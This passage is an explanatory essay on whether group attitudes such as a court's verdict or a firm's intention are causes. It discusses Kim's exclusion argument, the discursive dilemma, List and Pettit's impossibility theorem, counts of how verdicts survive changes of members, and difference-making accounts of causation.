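# Member substitution and whether group attitudes are causes

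## What are group attitudes, and why might they seem to cause nothing?

A group attitude is a judgment, goal or intention that belongs to a group itself, as when people say that a court has ruled, a firm intends to expand or a government wants to stay in power. It need not match what most of the members think, and it often persists after they leave. A court's ruling, for example, can stay in force after the judges retire. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether group attitudes cause anything. On one view, the members do all the causing, and talk of what the group wants is shorthand. The philosophers Christian List, Philip Pettit and Peter Menzies have defended group-level causes, relying on the fact that a group's attitude can stay the same while its members change. Much of the debate is therefore about member substitution, which means replacing one or more members, actually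 or hypothetically, while the group continues.

Suppose a firm's board of seven directors votes five to two to sell a warehouse. A lawyer, who may privately think the sale foolish, drafts the contract, and an agent finds a buyer. By the time the buyer signs, two of the five directors who voted in favour have left the firm, but the sale still goes through. It seems natural to say that the warehouse was sold because the firm had decided to sell it.

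A firm like this is a group agent, an organised group that has goals and representations of its own and acts on them. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List defines an agent in general as a system with beliefs about its environment, goals for that environment, and a capacity to pursue the goals in line with the beliefs. A group agent meets these conditions through its members' contributions. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the agent is conscious or has any moral standing. List defines attitudes by their function, which avoids the circularity of defining group attitudes as the attitudes of group agents and group agents as the groups that have such attitudes. A belief is whatever state of the system serves to represent the environment, and a goal is whatever state sets a target for action. In the firm, the votes, the minutes and the officers' readiness to follow them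 together steer the firm towards a sale, and this whole arrangement is its intention to sell.

Many collections of people fail this test. The crowd that happens to be in Times Square has no procedure for forming a goal, and a stampede is better explained as a by-product of many individual reactions than as the crowd's decision. Cooperation is not enough either. Workers on strike act together, but *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) still counts the individual workers as the agents.

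Someone could grant all this and still suspect that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is a metaphor, meaning only that its managers, directors or shareholders intend it. List answers that economists and scholars of international relations explain what firms and states do by treating them as rational agents, and that if an explanation needs a property, we have provisional reason to think the property is real. A good argument that group attitudes cause nothing could overturn this presumption.

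### Three kinds of collective attitude

Some claims about what a group thinks are shorthand, and it helps to set them aside. List distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes, and it depends on the rule used to combine them. If 60 per cent of the firm's employees favour selling the warehouse, then the employees favour it under majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. A price can also serve as a summary. When a bet that pays one dollar if a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, an observer can read the price as the market's 60 per cent confidence in that candidate. Nobody in the collective has to act on the summary or even know of it. In 1975, Anthony Quinton took all talk of group minds to be summary of this kind, so that "the working class is determined to resist a law" means that all or most workers are determined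 to resist it.

A common attitude is one that every member of a group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Money depends on common attitudes, because a banknote keeps its value only while people accept it and expect others to. Common attitudes can therefore have large social effects without any group agent, since the people who use a currency need not form an organisation.

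A corporate attitude belongs to a group as an agent and guides what the group does. It can exist without either of the other kinds. For example, a state may act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs about matters most citizens have never thought about. The dispute is over whether corporate attitudes cause anything.

Aggregate and corporate attitudes also differ in how they depend on individuals. Given a method of adding up individual attitudes, the aggregate attitude on a question depends only on what individuals think about that question. A corporate attitude can also depend on what members think about connected questions, and on what they do. This is because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another (the discursive dilemma), so a group that has to act coherently must sometimes overrule its own majority on one of them. Quinton's translation then fails because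 the firm can hold a judgment that most of its directors reject, even though that judgment still depends on them.

### Supervenience and multiple realizability

This dependence is called supervenience. Group facts supervene on individual facts if there can be no difference at the group level without one at the individual level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club while every individual's beliefs, dealings with the others and so on stay the same. This kind of determination is not causal. The club exists as soon as the members have the relevant beliefs and relations, whereas a cause such as a spark produces a fire a moment later.

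A group-level state's realizer is the particular individual-level state that makes it hold on a given occasion. In the warehouse case, the realizer includes who the directors are, how each voted, and what the officers are prepared to do about it.

Supervenience runs in only one direction, so the individual facts can change a good deal while the group fact stays the same. Philosophers call a group state multiply realizable when many different individual states would each make it obtain. For example, seven directors who each vote yes or no can produce 128 different patterns of votes, and 64 of them contain a majority for selling. If the directors or their reasons for voting can also vary, the number of possibilities has no obvious limit. Harold Kincaid has made the same point about revolutions, bureaucracies and peer groups, and Keith Sawyer about churches, which quite different arrangements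 of people and beliefs can realize in different cultures.

The idea came from the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used it in the 1960s and 1970s to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics, and from the 1980s philosophers of social science used it to argue against reducing social theories to theories about individuals. If "church" corresponds to an open-ended list of arrangements of individuals, no single description of individuals can replace the word in a law of social science. This is a good argument against translating social terms one by one into terms about individuals, but it does not yet show that being a church, or intending to sell a warehouse, causes anything.

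### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, developed the best-known argument that it could not. He was arguing against the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical properties yet remain distinct from them. Kim (2002), in *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, summarizes the argument, and *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion* states several of its premises exactly. Let the effect be someone's arm moving, and let M be the intention to move it.

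1. Supervenience: whenever a person has M, the person also has some physical property P, and anything with P must have M.
2. Distinctness: M is neither identical with P nor reducible to it.
3. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. For the arm's movement, P is the obvious candidate.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.
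5. Ordinary arm movements are not genuine cases of overdetermination.
6. So P causes the movement, and M does not.

Overdetermination occurs when two causes are each enough to produce the same effect, as when two assassins shoot the same man or when faulty wiring and lightning start the same fire. Kim accepted that this happens, but found it absurd that it would happen every time anybody does anything. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, follows Ned Block in reading this as a contrast between occasional and systematic overdetermination, which he thinks is the most charitable reading of Kim. But Beakley argues that Kim's examples support only a weak principle, while the conclusion needs a much stronger one. Assassins are independent of each other in a way that an intention and its own physical base are not, so it is far from clear that the examples apply to mental causes. Morris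 (2022), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, also remarks that Kim said rather little about why mental causes should be excluded at all.

Kim concluded that anyone who wants beliefs to cause things has to give up step 2. He proposed defining a mental property by its causal role, finding the physical states that fill the role, and explaining how they fill it. Each instance of the mental property is then just an instance of whatever fills the role on that occasion, with the same causal powers. Kim thought this would work for belief and desire, though not for the felt quality of experience. Multiple realizability does not block this proposal, because Kim identifies instances one at a time and accepts that the general property may be a long, untidy disjunction.

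The argument applies to groups almost word for word. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2008) criticise a version of the exclusion principle that suits groups well. On this version, if a lower-level property suffices for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. Applied to the warehouse, the argument has these steps:

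1. The firm's intention to sell supervenes on what individuals think and do.
2. The intention is distinct from any particular pattern of individual thoughts and deeds, since other patterns would have realized it too.
3. The individual level is causally closed: any social event that has a cause has a sufficient cause in what individuals think and do. The actual thoughts and deeds of the directors, the lawyer, the agent and the buyer therefore suffice for the sale.
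4. By the exclusion principle, the firm's intention does not cause the sale.
5. The same reasoning applies to every group attitude, so only individuals cause anything.

Step 3 is less well supported than its counterpart in the argument about minds. Physicalists have general grounds for thinking that physical events have physical causes, but no comparable science supports the closure of the individual level. Floods and power cuts also affect firms. The individualist can repair the premise by adding the material surroundings to the individual facts, or can claim only that the individual facts were enough in this case, which is all the argument about the warehouse needs.

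The word "only" in the conclusion raises a more awkward problem. A director's belief supervenes on the state of the director's brain, and the brain on its chemistry. If the exclusion principle rules out the firm's intention as a cause, it seems to rule out the director's belief too, and then individuals as we ordinarily describe them cause nothing either. An individualist can avoid this result with Kim's reduction, which identifies the belief with its physical realizer on that occasion. But a defender of the firm can then identify the firm's intention with the votes in the same way. List defines group attitudes by their function, which is already the first stage of such a reduction. The group's decision would then be a cause, though only in the sense that these people's votes and actions are.

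### Passport queues, and two kinds of individualism

Suppose a government tightens its immigration rules and the passport queues at Heathrow grow longer. The ordinary explanation cites the rules. An individualist can instead explain the queues by what each person does. One officer, say, spends four minutes on a family instead of two, another takes a student aside for questions, and the passengers behind them wait. The length of the queue follows from the full details about every officer and passenger. According to the exclusion principle, those details are then the cause, and the stricter rules, which supervene on what officials and others think and do, are not.

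Kim's principle concerns causes that operate at the same time. The rival to what the officers do today is therefore the fact that the rules are in force while they work, not the minister's signature some weeks earlier, which can be an earlier link in the same causal chain. Some individualists would also refuse to call a rule a social fact, because they think it only expresses individuals' beliefs about how people should act. Disputes in this area often go wrong because the two sides count different facts as social.

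Two claims about such a case are easily confused. The first is that there are no queues, border agencies or governments over and above people, their relations and their material surroundings. The second, which philosophers of social science call methodological individualism, is that explanations in the social sciences should cite individuals, their beliefs and their actions, and need not cite social phenomena. Methodological holists disagree, holding that some explanations must cite social phenomena. Jeroen Van Bouwel identifies three periods when this debate was especially lively: around 1900, with Max Weber on the individualist side and Émile Durkheim on the holist side; the 1950s, when Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper argued for individualism; and the 1980s and 1990s. Most holists today, including List and Spiekermann (2013) in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*,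 accept that individuals and their properties, perhaps with some material objects, fix the social facts. List and Spiekermann's holism is about which properties to cite in an explanation, and they posit no social substance in addition to the passengers.

The exclusion argument matters because, if it works, it leads from the claim about what exists to a claim about what causes things, and from there it is a short step to methodological individualism. One can accept the claim about causes and still reject methodological individualism. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, consider a rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. A full individual-level account would name the people who lost their jobs, grew frustrated and turned to crime. The account in terms of unemployment adds that crime was almost bound to rise, because if those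 people had not been driven to it, others would have been. A list of the actual offenders leaves this information out, and someone could value it while still holding that the offenders did all the causing.

List and Menzies go further and attack the exclusion principle itself. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference to its effect, and argue that the principle then holds in some cases and fails in others, depending on the facts. If the officer at one Heathrow desk had called in sick, a colleague would have taken the desk and applied the same rules, and the queue would have been about as long. If a different seven people had sat on the firm's board and had also decided to sell, the warehouse would still have been sold. If the effect would have followed whoever the members were, then the details of who they were and what each of them thought may not be the cause.

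## When does a group's judgment survive a change of members, opinions or voting rule?

Whether a group would have reached the same judgment with different members depends on its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's. The rule takes as input a profile, a full list of which member holds which judgments. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, expects a group agent to keep adjusting its attitudes to circumstances "robustly over changes in or of its personnel", which covers new opinions among existing members as well as new members. A group can also change the rule itself. These three changes have quite different effects, which can be illustrated with a court of three judges.

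### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that a court with several judges can reach different verdicts from the same opinions, depending on how it counts them. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three judges, A, B and C, deciding whether a defendant is liable for an injury. Let p be the claim that the defendant's negligence caused the injury, and q the claim that the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person. The defendant is legally liable if and only if both are true, so finding the defendant liable amounts to accepting "p and q".

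| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a court that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict itself by accepting p, accepting q and rejecting "p and q". This happens because the majorities consist of different people. A and C support p, B and C support q, and only C supports both.

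If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant is found not liable. If they vote on p and q separately and then draw the conclusion that follows, the defendant is found liable. Legal scholars call this divergence the doctrinal paradox. Pettit prefers the term "discursive dilemma" because the problem can affect any group that reasons about connected questions, and because he sees it as a hard choice and not strictly a paradox. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

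A group's judgment may even go against the view of every member. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has the support of two employees. If they vote on the claims and derive their decision from the results, the company will choose a sacrifice that none of them supports.

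A group may face related questions at different times. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority vote may contradict its earlier announcements. Pettit thinks this version of the problem is more common than the courtroom one, because groups often agree on what to do without agreeing on their reasons, but still build up a record that later decisions have to fit. By September, some of the people who voted in January may have left the party.

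### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting on each question can therefore fail. List and Pettit asked whether some other rule would do better, and proved that no rule can satisfy a short list of conditions that majority voting seems to make attractive. They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts either a proposition or its negation), consistent (never both), and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows, among the propositions under discussion, from the others they accept). The group's judgments should have these properties too, and the rule should meet three conditions:

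- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible profile of such judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members trade their sets of judgments with one another, so no one's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the three judges shows why no rule can meet all these conditions. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court's answer on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it, and the same number must produce the same answer for every proposition. In the table, exactly two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well,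 which contradicts the negation it has already accepted. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it does not accept the negation. Closure then requires it to accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

The proof extends to larger groups. To get a court of five, add one judge who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Support for p, for q and for the negation of "p and q" each rises by one, so the same argument applies. With an even number of judges, List and Pettit use a profile in which "p and q" and its negation have equal support, so that the court must accept both or neither. The argument also applies to rules other than majority voting. A rule that requires two-thirds support fails, and so does one that always sides with the minority.

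The argument assumes classical logic. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites Porello's result that majority voting gives consistent judgments under some non-classical logics. It also cites Wen's result that a related impossibility persists in non-monotonic logics, where new information can undo an earlier conclusion. Most courts and firms reason classically about questions like liability, so the theorem applies to them.

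List and Pettit conclude that groups that are rational give up at least part of one of the conditions. Some groups may never meet a troublesome profile, because their members think alike in the right way. It is enough that the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that person's consistent judgments.

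A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or give up completeness by requiring a large supermajority. List proved that if a group votes on k propositions (counting a proposition and its negation as one), it will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. For p, q and "p and q", the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a court of three means all three judges. The court in the table would then have no view on any of the questions, so it could not decide the case. The remaining condition a group could give up is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves regard as the most open to dispute.

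### Why the whole set of judgments matters

Suppose the court votes on p and q and derives its verdict on liability from the results. With the votes in the table, it finds the defendant liable. Now suppose that B accepts only p instead of only q, while A still accepts only p and C still accepts both. C would still vote for liability, and A and B would still vote against it. But q now has only one supporter, so the court clears the defendant. Someone who knew each judge's views on p and q could therefore work out the court's verdict, but someone who knew only how each judge would vote on liability could not.

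List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition, and must instead be a function of their sets of judgments across many propositions. They call this "setwise" supervenience, as opposed to "proposition-wise". This is because a group that settled every proposition only by the votes on that proposition, and in the same way each time, would satisfy systematicity. By the theorem, it could then be sure of complete and consistent judgments only by giving some members special weight or ruling out some profiles.

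The word "generally" is needed here because the 2002 theorem rules out using the same method for every proposition, but not deciding each proposition separately by different methods. A court could accept p only if all three judges accept it, treat q and "p and q" in the same way, and otherwise accept the negation. All the judges accept "p and q" exactly when all of them accept p and all of them accept q, so this court never contradicts itself, and it always reaches a verdict. Its judgment on liability depends only on the votes on liability. But p needs three supporters while its negation needs only one, so any single judge can block a finding of liability. Later theorems replace systematicity with other conditions, including ones that exclude this kind of bias. For the simple case of p and q, though, the setwise conclusion depends partly on our not wanting to give every member a veto.

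List and Pettit's book-length account of their theory, *Group Agency* (2011), uses the term "holistic" for the same idea. Kang's *Can Groups Be Agents?* (2015) quotes the book's definition, on which the members' sets of attitudes across the propositions determine the group's set of attitudes across them. The book also describes two kinds of autonomy that a group can have from its members. Autonomy is weak when the members' judgments on a conclusion are not sufficient to settle the group's judgment on it, as in the example of B's change of mind. It is strong when those judgments are not even necessary. A court that votes on p and q also has strong autonomy, because a clerk can work out the verdict without asking any judge about liability.

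Both kinds of autonomy are compatible with supervenience, because the same individual views on p and q, under the same rule, always give the same verdict. Supervenience alone does not establish that a judgment that depends on individuals in this indirect way is reducible to facts about them, but Kurt Sylvan has argued, against List and Pettit, that it is.

### The premise-based and straw-vote procedures

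The premise-based procedure favours p and q over liability. The group picks some propositions as premises, takes a majority vote on each, and accepts whatever follows from the results. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) contrasts it with the conclusion-based procedure, in which members vote only on the conclusion and the group forms no judgment about the premises. A court using this second procedure can therefore find the defendant not liable, but it has no collective view about why.

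The premise-based procedure is safe only if the premises are logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is consistent. The premises must also settle the other questions, or the group's judgments may be incomplete. Logic alone does not always identify a single set of premises. In an example from *Group Agency*, a panel of experts must judge whether carbon emissions are above a certain threshold, whether emissions above that threshold would lead to at least 1.5 degrees of warming over three decades, and whether such warming will occur. As Kang explains, the experts' votes can produce majorities for the emissions claim and the conditional claim but against the forecast. If the panel treats the emissions claim and the conditional claim as premises, it predicts the warming. But the emissions claim and the forecast are also logically independent. If the panel treats those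 as its premises, it accepts the emissions claim, rejects the forecast, and has to reject the conditional claim.

A group can also divide the premises among its members, which List and Pettit call the distributed premise-based procedure. A member's opinion on a premise assigned to others then has no effect on the group's judgment. In Kang's illustration, one expert judges the level of emissions and the other two judge the conditional. If one of those two is replaced by someone who agrees about the conditional but disagrees about emissions, the panel's forecast stays the same.

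The straw-vote procedure, which also appears in *Group Agency*, leaves more to the members' discretion. They take up propositions one at a time and hold a provisional majority vote on each. After each vote, someone checks whether the result is consistent with what the group has already accepted. If it is not, the members decide together which of the conflicting judgments to give up. In the court's case, majorities provisionally accept p and q but then reject liability, which is inconsistent with accepting both. The judges might then accept liability, or they might keep the majority view that the defendant is not liable and reconsider whether there was a duty of care. Pettit points out that the second course is just as logical, although legal doctrine discourages judges from reasoning backwards in this way.

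So the same provisional votes can lead to different final judgments under the straw-vote procedure, depending on what the judges say to one another after noticing the conflict. Kang objects to List and Pettit that either a group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes, or the functions they describe produce something other than the attitudes the group holds as an agent. If "members' attitudes" means their provisional votes, the first alternative is true of the straw-vote procedure. That would not refute supervenience, because the individual facts also include how each judge responds to the conflict and what each then agrees to. But the provisional votes alone are not enough to predict what such a group will decide.

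### Changing the voting rule

With the premise-based procedure, by contrast, we can count exactly how often a judgment survives. Each of the three judges can accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles.

Under the premise-based procedure, the court accepts "p and q" when at least two judges accept p and at least two accept q. The three judges can vote on p in eight ways, four of which give p a majority. The same is true of q, so the court accepts both in 4 × 4 = 16 profiles. Under the conclusion-based procedure, at least two judges must each accept both claims. All three do in one profile. Exactly two do in nine others, because any of the three judges can be the one who doesn't, and that judge can hold any of three other combinations of opinions. The court therefore accepts "p and q" in 10 profiles.

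The 10 profiles in which a majority accepts "p and q" are all among the 16 in which a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes, whatever passes a majority vote on the conclusion also passes on the premises, because any judge who accepts "p and q" accepts both p and q. The other six profiles are the six arrangements of the discursive dilemma, in which one judge accepts both claims, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. The two procedures therefore agree in 58 of the 64 profiles and disagree in 6.

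Suppose the court replaces the premise-based procedure with the conclusion-based one while every judge's opinions stay the same. A finding of liability survives in 10 of the 16 profiles that produced it, and a finding of no liability survives in all 48. If the court makes the opposite change, every finding of liability survives, and so do 48 of the 54 findings of no liability. *Group Agency* points out that two groups whose members have identical attitudes can form different group attitudes because they use different procedures.

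Which verdicts are at risk also depends on how the questions are connected. Pettit describes a court that must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. The judges favour a retrial by two to one in a direct vote, but reject each ground by two to one when they vote on the grounds separately. With questions connected this way, the positive verdict passes in more profiles under the conclusion-based procedure (54) than under the premise-based procedure (48).

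The procedures disagree in six of the 64 profiles, and this share rises with the size of the group. In a very large group whose members are equally likely to hold each of the four combinations of opinion, about a quarter will accept both p and q, so a direct vote on "p and q" will almost always fail. But p and q will each have a majority in half of the profiles, and both will have one in a quarter of them, so the procedures will disagree in nearly a quarter of all profiles. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and similar views among the members would lower the figure, but the example gives no reason to expect the choice of procedure to matter only in small groups.

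### Changing one member's opinions

If the court keeps the premise-based procedure but one judge's opinions change, the result is one of nine neighbouring profiles, because any of the three judges could switch to any of three other combinations of opinion. How many of the nine still produce a finding of liability depends heavily on the starting profile.

| Starting profile | Number of such profiles | Neighbours in which the court still accepts "p and q" |
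|---|---|---|
| All three judges accept both claims | 1 | 9 of 9 |
| Two accept both, one rejects one claim | 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Two accept both, one rejects both claims | 3 | 3 of 9 |
| One accepts both, one only p, one only q | 6 | 2 of 9 |

When the court is unanimous, nothing that one judge does can matter, because the other two still form a majority for both claims.

If judges A and B accept both claims and C accepts only p, the verdict also survives any change in C's opinions, which accounts for three of the five cases. If A's opinions change, the verdict survives only if A still accepts q, because B is the only other judge who does. A must therefore move to accepting q alone, which is the fourth case. The same change by B is the fifth. If C instead rejects both claims, the verdict again survives any change in C's opinions, but it now requires both A and B to accept both claims, so it doesn't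 survive any change in either judge's opinions.

In a dilemma profile, each claim has only a bare majority, so any change of mind by the judge who accepts both will overturn the verdict. The judge who accepts only p can change in only one way that preserves it, by coming to accept q as well, and likewise for the judge who accepts only q. The verdict therefore survives two of the nine possible changes by a single judge, although the court divides two to one on each premise, just as a court does when two judges accept both claims and the third accepts neither.

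Over all 16 profiles, a finding of liability survives 9 + 30 + 9 + 12 = 60 of the 144 possible changes in one judge's opinions, or about 42 per cent. A finding of no liability is much more secure, surviving 348 of 432 changes, or about 81 per cent, because most profiles lead to that verdict. Findings of liability are only slightly more stable under the premise-based procedure than under a direct vote, where they survive 36 of 90 changes, or 40 per cent. Setwise supervenience makes a group's judgment depend on its members in a more complicated way, but in this example that adds little stability.

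A finding of liability survives less often when more judges change their opinions. It survives in 132 of 432 cases (31 per cent) if exactly two of the three judges change theirs, and in 48 of 432 (11 per cent) if all three do.

We chose to count every alternative opinion equally in these percentages, but a judge who accepts both claims is probably more likely to doubt one of them than to reject both. If we allow only one judge to change one answer, each profile has six neighbours instead of nine, and the verdict survives in half of the cases (48 of 96).

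Size makes a larger difference. Suppose a board of seven directors uses the same premise-based procedure on p and q, and we again count all profiles equally. If one director changes one answer, a decision to accept "p and q" survives about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent in a body of 101 members. A large group's judgments can look stable only because one vote seldom changes the result.

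### Replacing the members

If judge C retires and the replacement, judge D, accepts exactly what C accepted, the votes stay the same and so does the verdict. This holds in all 64 profiles and under every rule that gives D's votes the same weight as C's. Such a swap shows that the verdict does not depend on C in particular, but it doesn't show whether the verdict would have been the same if the judges had held different opinions.

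Under an anonymous rule, the verdict also stands if the judges exchange opinions among themselves, because only the number of judges with each set of opinions matters. If we ignore who holds which opinions, the 64 profiles reduce to 20 patterns, and just 5 of these lead to a finding of liability under the premise-based procedure. In the terms of the earlier argument about minds, the finding is multiply realizable, and it has many more realizers when we include the judges' identities than when we count only the patterns of opinion. Listing all the people who could have held the same opinions can therefore make a judgment sound more robust than it is.

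If the newcomer brings new opinions, the effect on the vote is the same as if the old judge had changed their mind, so the table above applies. Suppose that a random judge leaves and the replacement is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of opinion, including the old judge's. A finding of liability then survives in 108 of 192 cases, or 56 per cent. If the whole bench is replaced in this way, the chance that the new court will also find the defendant liable is 16 in 64, the same as for any court picked at random. The old verdict then has no influence on the new one, unless the way judges are selected or a respect for precedent links the two.

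Many groups keep their judgments when members change. The party in List and Pettit's example does not repeat its January vote every time somebody joins. Its announcement stays on record, and members act on it until the party revises it. Such a judgment can outlast both the people who voted for it and the opinions that led them to do so. The individual facts on which it supervenes must then include past votes and the present members' willingness to be bound by them, which a profile of current opinions on p and q leaves out. When the members vote again, the judgment no longer stands just because it is on record, and the counts above become relevant.

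A newcomer can also affect the votes of the people who stay. Under the straw-vote procedure, a new judge might convince the others to give up q where the old one would have convinced them to keep it. The final votes would then differ even if the replacement left the profile of provisional votes unchanged.

Some rules give one person far more influence than the others. In his 2023 paper, Pettit discusses Thomas Hobbes's idea that a group can form by authorizing a single spokesperson, whose word then settles what the group thinks. If judge A has that authority on a court of three, a finding of liability survives any change in B or C, but not a change that leads A to reject either claim. The finding therefore survives six of nine changes from every profile that leads to it, a higher rate than the premise-based procedure achieves overall. It would be odd to conclude that the spokesperson's court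 has more of a mind of its own, because its verdict follows A's opinion and is stable when B and C change only in the sense that their opinions do not count.

How far a judgment survives therefore depends on the rule, the starting profile, and the changes we consider. In a dilemma profile, the verdict stands if all three judges are replaced by successors who vote exactly as they did, but if one of the original judges adopts a different set of opinions, it falls in seven cases out of nine. Whether the verdict's effects, such as the payment of damages, would survive a change in its realizer is a separate question, which List and Menzies discuss as "realization-insensitivity".

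## What does it mean for a cause not to depend on how it is realized?

If the three judges had held different opinions that also led the court to find the defendant liable, the defendant would presumably still have paid damages. List and Menzies think that facts of this kind determine whether the finding or the particular opinions behind it caused the payment. They introduce the idea with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck only at red objects. The pigeon pecks at a red target that happens to be crimson.

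The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, and its being red supervenes on its being crimson. By the exclusion principle, then, the redness did not cause the peck. But saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson falsely suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Yablo calls the redness proportional to the effect, meaning that it is only as specific as it needs to be, whereas the crimson is too specific. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he makes a weaker claim, that it is better to cite the redness, and a stronger one, that the redness caused the peck and the precise shade did not. The argument against exclusion needs the stronger claim, because Kim could agree that "red" is the more informative answer and still insist that the crimson caused the peck.

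The second example, which James Woodward was the first to discuss, comes from neuroscience. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. They wrote a program that used firing patterns to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes have the same average. So the monkey could have had the same intention with a different sequence, and List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the exact sequence did not. The recordings support this only indirectly, because they show only correlations. A direct test would be to change the sequence while preserving the intention, and see whether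 the monkey still reached.

### Two conditionals

In both examples, the better candidate is the one that makes a difference to the effect. A property is a difference-making cause of an effect if two conditionals are true:

- Positive: if the property were present, the effect would be present.
- Negative: if the property were absent, the effect would be absent.

We can call these two halves positive and negative tracking. The target's redness satisfies both, but its being crimson satisfies only the first, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

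Together, the two conditionals determine how specific a cause has to be. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, lower doses do nothing, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" is not specific enough to be the cause, because a patient who took 100 mg would not recover, so the positive conditional fails. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because a patient who took 200 mg would also recover, so the negative conditional fails. "A dose of at least 150 mg" satisfies both conditionals.

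A sufficient condition can therefore fail to be a cause. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but the pill makes no difference, because he would not have become pregnant without it. If causes are difference-makers, the pigeon and the monkey are counterexamples to Kim's exclusion principle.

Kim would not have accepted them as counterexamples, because he thought causes produce their effects, and he took production to be a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whom he cites, explains what production is. If it means only that the effect reliably follows, then the man's pill produces his not becoming pregnant. They add that controlled experiments look for difference-makers, and that we need difference-makers if we want to control something.

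List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, allow that there may be both producing causes and difference-making causes. When boiling water breaks a sealed flask, the producing cause may be the motion of certain molecules. The difference-making cause is the boiling, since the flask would also have broken if the water had boiled with its molecules arranged slightly differently. Someone who thinks that only production is real causation can therefore accept everything that follows about difference-making and still hold that only individuals produce what a firm does. The disagreement would then be about which relation matters when we explain or try to change the firm's behaviour.

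### Which possibilities count

List and Menzies adapt the philosopher David Lewis's standard account of conditionals, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways that things could have been. We picture the actual world surrounded by nested spheres of worlds, where a world in a smaller sphere is more similar to ours than a world outside it. To test "if P were true, Q would be true", we find the smallest sphere that contains any world where P is true. The P-worlds in that sphere are the closest P-worlds, and the conditional is true if and only if Q is true in all of them.

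For Lewis, the innermost sphere contains only the actual world, because no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. So when P and Q are both actually true, the closest P-world is our own, and "if P were true, Q would be true" is automatically true. This has an odd result for a different pigeon, one that pecks only at crimson, when it is shown a crimson target. "If the target were red, the pigeon would peck" is true simply because the target is red and the pigeon pecks. The negative conditional, "if the target were not red, the pigeon would not peck", is also true. The target's redness would therefore count as a cause of the peck, even though this pigeon ignores most shades of red.

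List and Menzies avoid this by letting the innermost sphere contain worlds besides our own, a condition they call weak centring. If it includes worlds where the target is scarlet, the positive conditional is false for the crimson-loving pigeon, as it should be. They point out that Lewis did not want every small difference between worlds to count towards their overall similarity, so worlds that differ from ours only in ways that don't count can also belong in the innermost sphere.

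They also argue from ordinary reasoning. "If I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" does not imply "if I stirred sugar and castor oil into my tea, it would taste sweet". Under Lewis's rule, the inference becomes valid whenever the tea actually contains both sugar and castor oil. But someone deciding what to put in the tea needs to know whether the inference is valid before knowing what the tea will contain.

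### The board sells a division

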